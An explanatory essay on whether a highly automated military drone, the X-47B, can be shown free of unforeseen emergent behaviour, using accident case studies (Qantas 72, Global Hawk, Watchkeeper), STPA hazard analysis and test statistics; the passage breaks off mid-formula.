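# Can a highly automated military drone such as the X-47B be shown free of hidden emergent behaviour?

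## The X-47B and what counts as emergent behaviour

The X-47B was an unmanned jet that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy to test whether such an aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier. The company made two, and the first flew in February 2011. Neither ever carried a weapon. Onboard software handled the take-off, the approach to the ship and the landing, while people told the aircraft where to go and could call off a landing.

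A few flights will show whether such an aircraft can land. It is harder to find out whether it might one day do something that nobody designed and no test has revealed. Engineers call the behaviour of the whole aircraft emergent when it comes from interactions among its parts, operators and surroundings and could not be predicted from any part alone. Some emergent behaviour is planned, but the unforeseen kind is the concern here, and "emergent" on its own will refer to that kind.

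Engineers cannot inspect a behaviour that has never appeared, as they can a cracked turbine blade or a wrong line of code. If the behaviour has not appeared in a hundred flights, those flights do not show whether the aircraft is incapable of it or the circumstances that would trigger it have not yet occurred together.

People were asking this question about the X-47B by August 2014. Holloway (2014), in *Article on 'Certifiable Trust' ; report on Autonomy Research*, asked a mailing list of system-safety engineers for their views on a recent piece in the trade magazine Aviation Week, Warwick's *'Certifiable Trust' Required To Take Autonomous Systems Past 'Unmanned'*. Spriggs (2014), of the British air traffic control company NATS, replied the next morning that a picture caption described the X-47B as highly automated but free of "hard-to-test emergent behavior". He asked how this was known,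 and suggested that such behaviour might not have emerged yet, which would itself make it hard to test.

### What the software did and what people did

The Navy's 2007 contract called for an autonomous aircraft that suited carriers and evaded radar, according to Popular Science's 2012 article *I Am Warplane*. Northrop Grumman's engineers wrote an autopilot with a layer of decision-making software above it, then ran the software through tens of thousands of simulated missions and corrected it along the way. Nextgov's *Autonomous drone poses no technology challenges for Navy, official says* reports that in late 2012 a programme director at the company put the total at 3.5 million lines of code. Much of the software and test evidence is not public, so an outsider can describe what the aircraft did but can seldom check why.

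On the way to the ship, the aircraft received the carrier's position, speed and pitch over a data link 100 times a second and adjusted its path to match. Engineers had reduced the Navy's manual of carrier operations, more than 100 pages long, to 53 commands that officers could send digitally. The landing signal officer, who judges each approach from the deck, could still use a modified hand-held switch to order a wave-off, in which the aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. If the data link failed on approach, the X-47B would also wave off, fly past the carrier, clear the other aircraft and circle round for another attempt. If the link never came back, the software would search for a runway on land and, as a last resort, ditch the aircraft in the sea.

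Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* (2013) describes how, when the X-47B was away from the ship, an operator used a keyboard and mouse to pick a point on a map, and the flight computer worked out the banking and throttle needed to get there. On deck, people had more direct control, using a control unit for thrust, nose wheel and brakes. Northrop Grumman (2014) wrote that mission operators had full control during flight manoeuvres, while journalists wrote that the aircraft flew itself. Both descriptions fit, because the operators chose the task and could change or cancel it, and the software did the flying.

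The 2013 article in Popular Science concluded from this arrangement that people always know exactly what the aircraft is doing, because it never makes a decision that people have not programmed into it. The premise is believable, but the conclusion does not follow, because somebody can know every rule in a program without knowing what the rules do together, in an order and at a moment that nobody has tried. The 53 commands alone can form 53³ = 148,877 different sequences of three, and about 418 million sequences of five. The aircraft may well have refused many of these, and different sequences can leave it in the same condition, but the count also ignores timing, wind, fuel, faults and other traffic. A system's state space is the set of all possible combinations of its inputs, internal memory, modes and surroundings, and no test programme for an aircraft of this sort covers more than a tiny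 fraction of it.

The caption is probably right if it means only that the X-47B did not invent its own responses. Aviation Week's *Pursuing Autonomous Systems For Unmanned Aircraft* treats autonomy as behaviour that nobody can define and program in advance, which is why certification authorities dislike it. The X-47B ran fixed rules, and the public descriptions support this narrow reading. Spriggs took the caption as a claim about everything the aircraft could do, and his objection to that claim stands, because fixed rules can also interact to produce emergent behaviour.

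### The flight record

The X-47B first flew on 4 February 2011 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The flight lasted the planned 29 minutes and reached 5,000 feet, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-47B takes to skies for first time* (2011). Popular Science reported in 2012 that engineers had planned 50 flights to explore the aircraft's limits but stopped after 16 because it performed so consistently. Mowry (2012), in *X-47B demonstrates airworthiness, Team Edwards support continues*, instead gives 23 flights at Edwards by May 2012, and Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the 23 to both aircraft together. The lower figure may rest on an earlier date or a narrower definition.

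Stopping the flight tests early made sense if the aim was to confirm that the aircraft flew as predicted, but less sense if it was to rule out behaviour that nobody predicted. An aircraft can fly consistently in the conditions tested and still behave oddly in others.

The X-47B made its first catapult launch from a carrier on 14 May 2013. On 10 July it made the first arrested landing at sea by an unmanned aircraft, using a hook under its tail to catch a wire stretched across the deck of the USS George H.W. Bush. *PHOTO RELEASE*, a notice from the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), records the programme's 100th flight on 18 September 2013.

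Later trials added new conditions. NAVAIR's *Navy X-47B Unmanned Combat Air System completes carrier tests* (2013) describes flights that November in stronger winds and from different directions than before. In August 2014 the aircraft shared the carrier's landing pattern with a piloted F/A-18 for the first time, and the crew tried moving it around the deck at night, according to NAVAIR's *X-47B achieves new set of firsts aboard USS Theodore Roosevelt*. The carrier totals, added up from the Navy's notices, are these:

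| Period | Catapult launches | Touch-and-goes | Arrested landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to July 2013 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| November 2013 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| Total before the August 2014 trials | 8 | 30 | 7 |
| 17–24 August 2014 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Total after the August 2014 trials | 13 | 39 | 11 |

In April 2015 an X-47B also refuelled from a tanker in flight, the last of the programme's main tasks. The Navy then turned to a different aircraft, the MQ-25A tanker.

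Faults disrupted several X-47B test flights. On 15 July 2013, an X-47B on its way to the USS George H.W. Bush turned back because of what the Navy called a minor test instrumentation issue. FlightGlobal noted that this left the programme one short of its goal of three arrested landings. In November, a glitch delayed a launch from the USS Theodore Roosevelt by about two hours, according to USNI News' *Navy Restarts X-47B Carrier Testing* (2013). On 17 August 2014, the second aircraft developed technical problems shortly after take-off and returned to base, as The BayNet's *Unmanned/Manned Carrier Cooperation* reported. Nobody was hurt, and such faults are ordinary in a test programme. But an outsider cannot tell from phrases such as "technical problems" whether a part broke, a programmer made a mistake or several sound parts interacted badly.

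### The aborted landing of July 2013

The best-documented anomaly happened on the day of the first landing. After two successful arrested landings, the X-47B launched for a third. It carried three navigation computers that constantly compared results. The aircraft was about four miles behind the ship and two minutes from touchdown, with its hook and wheels down, when one computer's result differed from those of the other two. It broke off the approach without a human command, flew past the carrier and reported the problem. Navy officials gave this account the next day in Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013).

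Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) covers the same briefing and gives the same account, including the Navy's phrase "autonomous wave off". The test team then chose to skip the third landing and sent the aircraft to NASA's airfield at Wallops Island in Virginia. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* also reports the diversion and attributes it to a minor error in one of the three navigation computers. In *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013), by contrast, the drone "was told to abort". The most likely explanation is that this version combines two steps, since the software broke off the approach and people then ordered the diversion.

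Nearly everything about this incident had been designed in advance, though it could be mistaken for emergent behaviour because the aircraft did something unscheduled on its own. Designers fit three computers instead of one because they expect one to fail eventually, and the other two can then outvote it. They had also decided what the aircraft should do next. In Sicard (2013), *Navy: Glitch In X-47B Test Only Proves Unmanned Aircraft's Reliability*, Captain Jaime Engdahl, the Navy's programme manager, spoke of "pre-planned logic" and said that the operator had then followed the procedures in the test plan. The wave-off was also familiar by this time, since the Navy's tally of carrier approaches up to that summer includes five planned tests of it.

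So the July abort is useful evidence that one safeguard worked against one anticipated fault. It is only limited evidence about faults that nobody anticipated, for which the aircraft would have had no prepared response.

### Telling emergence from other trouble

Unforeseen emergent behaviour can arise from rules that are each sensible. Suppose a hypothetical aircraft similar to the X-47B must wave off whenever its navigation sources disagree for more than a second, then circle back and try the same approach again. A nearby ship is causing radio interference across the approach path, which makes the sources disagree on every attempt. The aircraft keeps waving off and circling until it runs short of fuel. No rule tells it to do this, no part has failed, and a reviewer who read either rule by itself would approve it.

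Emergent behaviour differs from a component failure, in which a part stops doing what its specification requires, as when a navigation computer stops working. It also differs from a coding error, in which a piece of the program never met its specification and a patient enough reviewer could find the mistake in that piece. Rarity does not make an event emergent either. The X-47B's designers had decided what should happen if the data link failed permanently, up to and including a landing in the sea, so such a failure would not be emergent even if it happened only once in a century.

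Emergent behaviour can be wanted or unwanted. Engineers want a carrier landing, which is emergent because no single part lands the aircraft; satellite navigation, the ship's motion data, the flight controls, the hook and the wire must work together. Groups of drones are a purer example. Kokar, Singh and Lu (2017), in *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems*, simulated four drones monitoring a plume, with the aim of keeping information about it as fresh as possible. Some control policies produced useful patterns in the group as a whole, but the simulations also produced undesirable ones, in which the drones bunched together or left a facility uncovered.

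These categories can overlap in one incident, since a broken part may start an interaction that nobody foresaw. A practical first test is whether every part met its specification. If so, and the aircraft still did something unforeseen, the cause lies in how the parts interact or in surroundings that the specifications left out. If a part did break, the next question is whether the aircraft responded as planned.

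Two harder cases, also invented, involve the navigation computers. In the first, all three run the same program with the same wrong line, so they agree on the same wrong position. The vote detects no disagreement, and the aircraft flies towards the wrong place. This is a coding error rather than emergent behaviour, even though it defeats the redundancy, because anyone could find the cause by reading the program in a single computer.

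In the other case, all three computers are healthy but read their sensors at slightly different instants. This makes no difference in steady flight, but in a sharp gust their answers differ by more than the permitted margin, and the vote excludes a healthy computer. The computers and the voting rule all meet their specifications. The failure arises from the relation between the timing, the margin and the gust, so it is emergent by the definition above.

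To an outside observer, a case like that would look very much like the events of July 2013. Navy officials described a computer that had failed or gone wrong, and a Northrop Grumman vice president told reporters that the fix might be as simple as a reboot. These accounts suggest an ordinary fault, but the officials' published remarks describe the disagreement without giving its root cause. The remarks show that the response was designed, but not what caused the fault.

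### How far emergence puts behaviour beyond prediction

Philosophers use "emergence" in a weak and a strong sense, and whether the X-47B can be shown free of hidden emergent behaviour depends on which sense applies. Weakly emergent behaviour follows from the parts and their interactions, but someone has to work through those interactions to discover it, often by simulation. The endless circling above is weakly emergent because anyone who ran the two rules together with the interference would see it. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions.

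There is no good reason to think that any aircraft has strongly emergent behaviour. If one did, no analysis of its design could ever rule out a surprise. An aircraft's behaviour follows from its code, its hardware, the laws of physics and whatever reaches it from outside, including its operators' commands. Some behaviour is hidden because these factors can combine in so many ways, and because engineers do not know in advance all the surroundings the aircraft will meet.

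Even weakly emergent behaviour can be hard to predict. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to learn what they will do at step one million is, in effect, to run the million steps. Studying the design of such a system will not reveal exactly what it will do, but it may still allow an engineer to prove limits on its behaviour. For example, if a counter in a program stops whenever it reaches 100, an engineer can be sure, without working out its value at any particular moment, that it never reaches 101.

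The researcher Jochen Fromm classifies emergence more finely, by type of feedback. In his first type, influence runs only from the parts to the whole. In the second, the whole also acts back on the parts, which may stabilise the system or push it further off course; Kokar, Singh and Lu simulated both varieties. The third type has several feedback loops and can include adaptation, and the fourth is strong emergence. The circling aircraft belongs to the second type, because its flight path keeps recreating the conditions that trigger the next wave-off. The scheme is mostly useful to engineers as a reminder to look for such loops.

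### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who asserts that the X-47B has no hidden emergent behaviour could mean any of three things. Let E be the set of unforeseen emergent behaviours that the aircraft could ever show, H the behaviours that would do harm, and C the behaviours that can occur within stated operating conditions, meaning a written range of weather, faults, traffic and missions. The claims are then:

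- no emergent behaviour at all: E is empty;
- no harmful emergent behaviour: E and H have no member in common;
- no harmful emergent behaviour within stated operating conditions: E, H and C have no member in common.

Each claim is logically stronger than the one below it. The first is almost impossible to establish for an aircraft with millions of lines of code. Establishing it would require complete lists of what the designers foresaw and what the aircraft can do, and even a harmless half-second hesitation after an odd pair of commands would refute it. The second claim excludes harmless quirks but still covers every storm, every pattern of damage and every operator mistake.

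Engineers have a chance with the third. They can also avoid set E by trying to show that no behaviour in C is harmful, whether or not it is emergent. This is a stronger claim, but it is often easier to show because nobody has to predict the surprising behaviour, although engineers do have to describe the harm precisely. A safety property is a statement that some bad state is never reached, for instance that the aircraft never descends below a given height unless it is cleared to land.

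The claim's weak points are now its conditions and its description. If the conditions are narrow enough, the claim is easy to support but useless to the Navy. Before November 2013 no X-47B had flown from a carrier in winds like those of that month's trials, and before August 2014 none had shared the landing pattern with a piloted jet. A claim limited to the earlier conditions would not have covered the later ones.

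Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that the specification, or a simulation, fits the real need and the real world. The aircraft that circles until its fuel runs low could pass verification, since it obeys both of its written rules. Only validation would reveal that the specification omits the case where an obstacle to landing is still there on the next attempt.

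Every test also needs a test oracle, the rule or person that decides whether the observed behaviour was correct. This was simple in July 2013, because the plan specified what should happen when a navigation computer went wrong. There may be no such rule for an unforeseen behaviour. If an automatic check records only where the wheels touch the deck, an aircraft that makes a strange, brief turn a mile out and then lands on the right spot will pass. Spriggs worried about behaviour that had not yet emerged, but a behaviour can also emerge during a test and be logged as a success.

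## How working parts can produce unplanned behaviour

In the invented example, two sensible rules and some radio interference were enough to keep an aircraft circling until its fuel ran short. Real accidents tend to follow a longer chain of events, but a few mechanisms account for many of them: software modes combine badly, control loops disturb one another, messages arrive late or in the wrong order, engineers make wrong assumptions about equipment they did not build, and operators react to automation that is also reacting to them.

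### Where interactions go wrong

A mode is a setting that determines which of the software's rules apply. Engineers often check each mode separately, which can miss problems that arise when an aircraft enters one mode in a condition left over from another. Suppose a carrier drone loses its data link halfway through a wave-off (an aborted landing). Its lost-link mode takes over and turns the aircraft towards a holding point, because the designer of that mode assumed that the aircraft would always enter it from cruising flight. But the aircraft is low and slow, with its wheels down and its engine still gaining power. Each mode works as specified, but the change between them leaves the aircraft close to stalling. Ten on-off settings allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 possible changes from one combination to another. Even if the design rules out 99 per cent of those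 changes, more than 10,000 remain to be checked.

Feedback causes another kind of trouble, because two control loops that are each stable may be unstable together. A control loop measures something, compares the result with the desired value, applies a correction and measures again. Suppose one loop on the invented drone corrects its height with the control surfaces, another does so with engine power, and each applies 1.2 times the correction needed. If the drone is 10 feet too high, either loop on its own would take it to 2 feet too low, then 0.4 feet too high, and the error would soon vanish. With both loops acting, the total correction is 2.4 times what is needed, and the drone goes from 10 feet too high to 14 feet too low, then 19.6 feet too high, then 27.4 feet too low. In general, a correction of strength k turns an error e into (1 − k)e, so the error shrinks only if k is between 0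 and 2. Testing either loop with the other switched off would not reveal the problem.

The timing and order of messages can matter as much as their content. Suppose an operator has told the drone to hold its position and now sends "resume". Before that message arrives, the software starts a hold of its own because another aircraft is crossing ahead. The "resume" arrives a tenth of a second later and cancels the new hold. Had it arrived before the new hold began, it would have ended only the old one, and the drone would have stayed clear. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two events comes first. Old data can do similar harm. If a faulty link repeats the same message for half a second while a ship's deck rises at two metres a second, an aircraft that relies on the link will aim a metre too low.

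An interface is a boundary where one part, or one organisation, passes data or commands to another. Each side makes assumptions about the other, and often nobody writes them down. The US lost a Global Hawk, a large, high-flying reconnaissance drone, because of such an assumption on 29 March 1999. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft was flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it picked up a flight-termination signal, the radio command that deliberately ends a flight, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The rules required staff to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and the two bases were in separate areas. Investigators said the Global Hawk's high altitude made it more likely to receive overlapping signals.

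On this account, the transmitter and receiver both worked, and the staff had no duty to coordinate with the other base, so the crash fits the strict definition of emergence. One could also fairly call the frequency rule a design error, although nobody could have found the error by inspecting the aircraft alone.

Operators add another feedback loop because they act on what they think the aircraft is doing. Suppose a drone drifts left to avoid traffic that the operator cannot see. The operator commands a right turn, sees no response and commands a larger one. When the traffic has passed, the software carries out the whole stored command and the drone swings hard to the right. This happens even though the avoidance rule is sound and the operator reacts reasonably, because neither accounts for the other.

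Investigators of another Global Hawk accident described something closer to a simple wrong command. On 6 December 1999 an aircraft landed at Edwards, came to a full stop and then accelerated again. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that it had mistakenly received a command to taxi at 155 knots, or about 287 kilometres an hour. Liang (2000), in *Air Force*, attributes the acceleration to a software glitch and says the aircraft veered off the runway and its nose gear collapsed. Both accounts can be right, since software can generate a wrong command. A single wrong number can explain the event, so it looks more like a design or planning error than emergence, though nothing between the command and the engine blocked the excessive speed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, counted 58 flights and 719.4 flight hours in the demonstration programme that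 included both 1999 accidents.

### Why deterministic software still surprises its makers

None of these mechanisms requires randomness in the software. A program is deterministic if the same inputs, arriving at the same times and with the same data in memory, always produce the same outputs. Engineers can replay a known failure in such a program until they understand it, but to discover a new failure they still have to find the inputs that trigger it.

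Sandor Veres, a professor of control engineering, said in an interview with Muehlhauser (*Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*) that the more complex the environment a robot can handle, the harder it is to verify and test all of its deterministic responses. He added that unreliable sensors make those responses partly probabilistic. Timing can also vary on an aircraft with several computers, because each may run on its own clock. Even if every program on board is deterministic, the order in which the computers exchange data can change slightly from one flight to the next.

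Testers also cannot assume that software that works at two input values will work at every value between them. A program that handles delays of 1.0 and 1.4 seconds may still fail at 1.2, because a comparison in the code sends it down a different branch at that value. Engineers can usually make this assumption about structures, since a beam that holds under loads of nine and eleven tonnes will normally hold under ten.

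### Qantas Flight 72

The Airbus A330's flight-control software had a gap of this kind for about sixteen years. On 7 October 2008, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose down. The movement threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) traces the accident to a faulty sensor unit and a filter that could not handle one pattern of bad data.

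The filter handled the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle grows too large, so the A330's computers push the nose down automatically when it does. Three units supplied readings. Computers commonly take the middle one of three readings, but two of the A330's sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. In some conditions, such as sideslip, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of the left sensor and one of the right-hand pair, with these safeguards:

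- If either reading strayed too far from the middle value of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If a reading stayed astray for more than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next average once without comparing it with the third reading or limiting how far it could jump.

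On Flight 72, the left-hand unit produced short bursts of false values, known as spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second wait but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another was present when the wait ended. It gave an angle of 50.6 degrees while the healthy sensor gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees and responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. They moved the elevators, which control pitch, 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch.

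The effect depended on the spacing between the spikes. A second spike that began 0.6 seconds after the start of the first and ended at 1.1 seconds would have done nothing, but the same spike half a second later would have passed through the filter. Airbus engineers reproduced the recorded elevator movement in simulation by letting the false value last about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the wait.

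A second interaction followed. Each flight computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, and Airbus had left their clocks unsynchronised so that the channels would sample data at slightly different times. This normally makes the comparison between channels more robust, but during the pitch-down it made them disagree. The system therefore recorded faults in computers that had nothing physically wrong and transferred their duties to others. After another pitch-down less than three minutes later, the flight-control system switched to a more basic mode with fewer protections.

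The filter's history shows how testing can fail to remove hidden behaviour. Airbus originally reused a design from its earlier A320. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, two sensors on one side were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct unit on the other side. Airbus redesigned the filter to correct this problem and added the 1.2-second wait, but the redesign introduced the flaw that injured people in 2008. Safety assessment, simulation and further tests of the new design did not reveal it.

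The safety assessment had listed the harmful outcome, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. It listed only one way false sensor data could cause this, two units giving wrong data at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The ATSB found that the sensor manufacturer's analysis did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. Its testers had no particular reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and could not try every possible pattern.

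By 2009, A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which spikes from one unit had caused an unwanted pitch-down. A clean test programme therefore establishes little about events this rare, as the next section shows in numbers. The sensor fault had appeared on only three known occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of that model, and investigators never established exactly what triggered it. In September 2006 the same unit, on the same aircraft, had set off false stall warnings over 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), a summary of the same investigation, identifies the unit's maker as Northrop Grumman, which also built the X-47B.

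Flight 72 combined a component failure, a design error and emergent behaviour. The sensor unit broke. The flight computers followed their specification, but it did not cover two spikes with that spacing. The dive was emergent because it required the combination of the sensor's pattern of errors, the filter's timing and the automatic stall protection. According to the ATSB, experts widely agree that software involved in serious accidents has usually worked as designed, and that the flaw is in the requirements. The bureau thought engineers could probably have found this flaw by systematically examining how the filter responded to all types of input in each mode, and especially during changes between modes. Such an examination is feasible for a small piece of software, but not for a whole aircraft.

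### False landings and a false roll

Military drones have had similar accidents, with no pilot on board to feel that something is wrong. The British Army's Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone made by Thales, lands itself. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that its flight computer has full authority over the control surfaces, and that operators on the ground can move them only by sending it commands.

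The computer has to detect when the aircraft has touched down. The software infers this from altitude and acceleration, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). A switch on the wheels would be more direct, but the Army wanted to use unprepared landing strips, and the manufacturer said that rough ground would probably break the switch. The drone does have a nosewheel switch, but it only prevents the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground.

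On 16 October 2014, a Watchkeeper drone was approaching West Wales Airport when its software wrongly registered a landing and pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. Another Watchkeeper crashed while trying to land at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015, and the inquiry's tasks included establishing whether the two accidents had similar causes. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'* attributes both crashes to bad weather combined with software flaws.

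The landing logic was a design error, and Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, called it flawed. The accidents were also partly emergent, because the logic did harm only when conditions in the air produced readings that resembled a landing. After 2014, however, a false landing was a known danger. Garwood concluded that flying with the same logic still carried an "undefined safety risk" unless somebody could show that no other conditions would lead to a false touchdown. That would take evidence that the list of dangerous conditions was complete, which is much harder to provide than one more example.

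Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the authority, criticised both Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works", according to Janes.

A Global Hawk lost on 21 June 2017 offers a closer parallel to Flight 72. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) reports that one of the aircraft's inertial navigators, which track its motion and attitude, produced false data, including a roll to the left that had not happened. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Accident Investigation Released* states that the aircraft then flew faster than its structure could withstand and broke up in the air. The aircraft's response to the navigator fault led to its loss. The A330 on Flight 72 was luckier because its protections responded to a danger that did not exist for only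 a couple of seconds, and its pilots then recovered.

### Looking for interactions on paper

Engineers prefer to find such chains before flight. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method proposed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands could be dangerous and why a person or program might still give them, as well as which parts might break.

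The work has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of every person and program that gives commands and the feedback each one receives. Next, they list when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could arise, for example through wrong feedback, a delayed message or a rule that does not fit the situation.

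The wave-off is a good command for practising STPA because it is itself a safety measure. On a hypothetical carrier drone, both the landing signal officer and the onboard software can order a wave-off. The software receives data about position, speed, fuel and whether the deck is clear. STPA covers four ways a command can be unsafe.

A drone may fail to abort its landing when a vehicle rolls onto the ship's landing area. If the ship transmits the deck's status only when it changes, and interference destroys the message reporting the change, the software still has "clear" in its memory and the drone continues its approach. The designers could have the ship repeat the deck's status every second and have the software treat a missing message as "not clear".

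A drone can follow its rules correctly and still act when it is unsafe. For example, it could abort its landing as its rules require and climb into a piloted jet that has just aborted its own. This could happen if the designers chose the climb path when only drones used the landing pattern, and nobody added a check for other traffic when piloted jets began using it too.

A wave-off, the command to abandon a landing, can be unsafe if it comes at the wrong time or if its steps happen in the wrong order. If the engine needs three seconds to reach full power and the drone is sinking at 3.5 metres a second, it could drop about ten metres before it begins to climb, so a command given eight metres above the deck may come too late. The delay could come from a filter that the designers added to prevent needless wave-offs, which waits a second to confirm a fault. Raising the nose before adding power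 would also be unsafe, because it would slow the aircraft when it is already flying near its minimum safe speed.

The software can stop a wave-off too soon or hold it too long. For example, it may end the wave-off two seconds into the climb, as soon as the original fault disappears, and try to rejoin an approach path that is now well below the drone. If it holds the wave-off too long, the drone climbs past its assigned height into another aircraft's airspace.

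These answers affect one another. A longer confirmation delay means fewer needless climbs into traffic but more late wave-offs, and treating silence as "not clear" means more wave-offs whenever the radio link is poor. Analysts who consider all four forms together can see these conflicts while the design is still easy to change. They can also turn each answer into a rule for the aircraft, and engineers may later be able to prove that the aircraft follows it.

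In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas use the X-47B's name in a teaching example about fuel in which no component has to fail. The example illustrates the method and is not evidence about the real aircraft's software. The aircraft has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so its software estimates the crosswind from sideslip higher up. The estimate is too high, and the software orders a wave-off although there is too little fuel for another attempt. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so he or she expects the aircraft to land and does not send the command that would force it to.

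In July 2023 the US Air Force first flew an XQ-58A drone under the control of software that had learned to fly in simulation. According to the same presentation, analysts assumed before the flight that this software might do anything at any time, and used STPA to examine whether the surrounding safeguards would cope. They found that one safeguard limited the size of each command but took no account of earlier ones, so it would not stop an oscillation from growing. Another switched the learned software off at set speeds and heights, but testers could not easily change these settings, so they could not test it without approaching the real limits. The analysts also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the learned software was in control, because the display could show "autonomy mode" when it was not.

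### How STPA compares with older methods

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each component could fail and traces the consequences forward. Engineers developed both for hardware, where they remain useful, but the ATSB collected several criticisms of their use on complex software. An FMEA generally covers one failure at a time, so it can miss combinations. NASA researchers noted that different safety engineers often produce substantially different fault trees for the same system.

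When the ATSB reviewed STPA, there was little direct evidence that it was better than other methods. In some early results it had found a larger number of hazardous scenarios than an approach based on fault trees, but few people had yet applied or evaluated it. The number of scenarios is also a weak measure, because a longer list may contain more trivial entries and still omit an important one. Bowers and Thomas report useful findings from the XQ-58A, but do not compare them with a fault tree or FMEA of the same aircraft. They judge that STPA need not be the only method used.

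Flight 72 is a useful test of the older methods because what they should have found is now known. Airbus worked backwards from an unwanted pitch-down and found that two faulty sensor units could cause it, but missed that one could. The sensor manufacturer's FMEA, which worked forwards from possible faults, missed the repeated spikes. STPA would have directed attention to a pitch-down command given when the wing was not close to stalling, but the Airbus assessment already included that danger, so any advantage would have had to come from STPA's causal scenarios. These would have prompted an analyst to ask how a false angle could get past the filter. The analyst would still have had to find the answer, perhaps by examining the end of the 1.2-second wait.

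STPA's four forms cover the ways of giving a command fairly thoroughly, but there is no fixed list of the circumstances that make a command unsafe, so analysts can write down only those they think of. The control-structure diagram has a similar weakness. If engineers at Edwards had drawn one for the Global Hawk in early 1999, they would probably have included their own flight-termination transmitter, but they would have included one in Nevada only if they had thought of it. Reviewers help, although research cited by the ATSB indicates that people find it relatively hard to detect omissions in one another's work. An STPA of the Watchkeeper could have added to the list of conditions that might cause a false landing, but it has no step that could meet Garwood's demand to show that there were no others.

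## What a clean test record can show

Analysis on paper may miss the circumstance that causes the trouble, so engineers also fly the aircraft and watch what it does. A long run of flights without a surprise is evidence against hidden behaviour, but only to the degree that the flights would probably have revealed the behaviour if it existed. Someone who glances into a hangar and sees no aircraft can be sure that none is there, but learns almost nothing about whether there is a loose screw on the floor.

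The public record does not settle whether the X-47B ever showed emergent behaviour in flight. Suppose, in the aircraft's favour, that it never did.

### From clean flights to an upper bound

Assume that some behaviour appears on each flight with the same unknown probability p, and that one flight has no effect on the next. The chance that a flight passes without the behaviour is 1 − p, so the chance of n such flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that gives the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore

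p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is more than about 30, 3/n is close enough, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

The X-47B programme reached its 100th flight in September 2013. A hundred clean flights are consistent with a behaviour that appears on up to about 3 per cent of flights, or one in 34. The aircraft had made only seven arrested landings before the trials of August 2014, and seven clean landings are consistent with a rate of up to about 35 per cent. (The rule of three would give 43 per cent, but it is inaccurate for so few landings.) The four landings that August lower the limit to about 24 per cent.

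These figures are upper limits on the rate of misbehaviour, not estimates of it. If the X-47B's true rate were above 3 per cent of flights, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. This does not mean that the aircraft misbehaved on 3 per cent of its flights, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that its true rate was below 3 per cent.

The same formula gives the chance of missing something rare. If a behaviour appears once in 1,000 flights on average, the chance of not seeing it in 100 flights is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. A programme would need 2,995 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A search directed at likely trouble can find such behaviour much faster than flying in whatever conditions come up.

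### What the flights add to earlier belief

Engineers usually want to know how probable it is that the behaviour is absent, and the upper bound does not tell them. For that they need Bayes' theorem, which combines what they believed before the flights with what the flights showed. Let P₀ be the probability, before any flight, that the behaviour is absent, and let q be the chance that it appears on any one flight if it is present. After n clean flights, the probability that it is absent becomes

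P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ).

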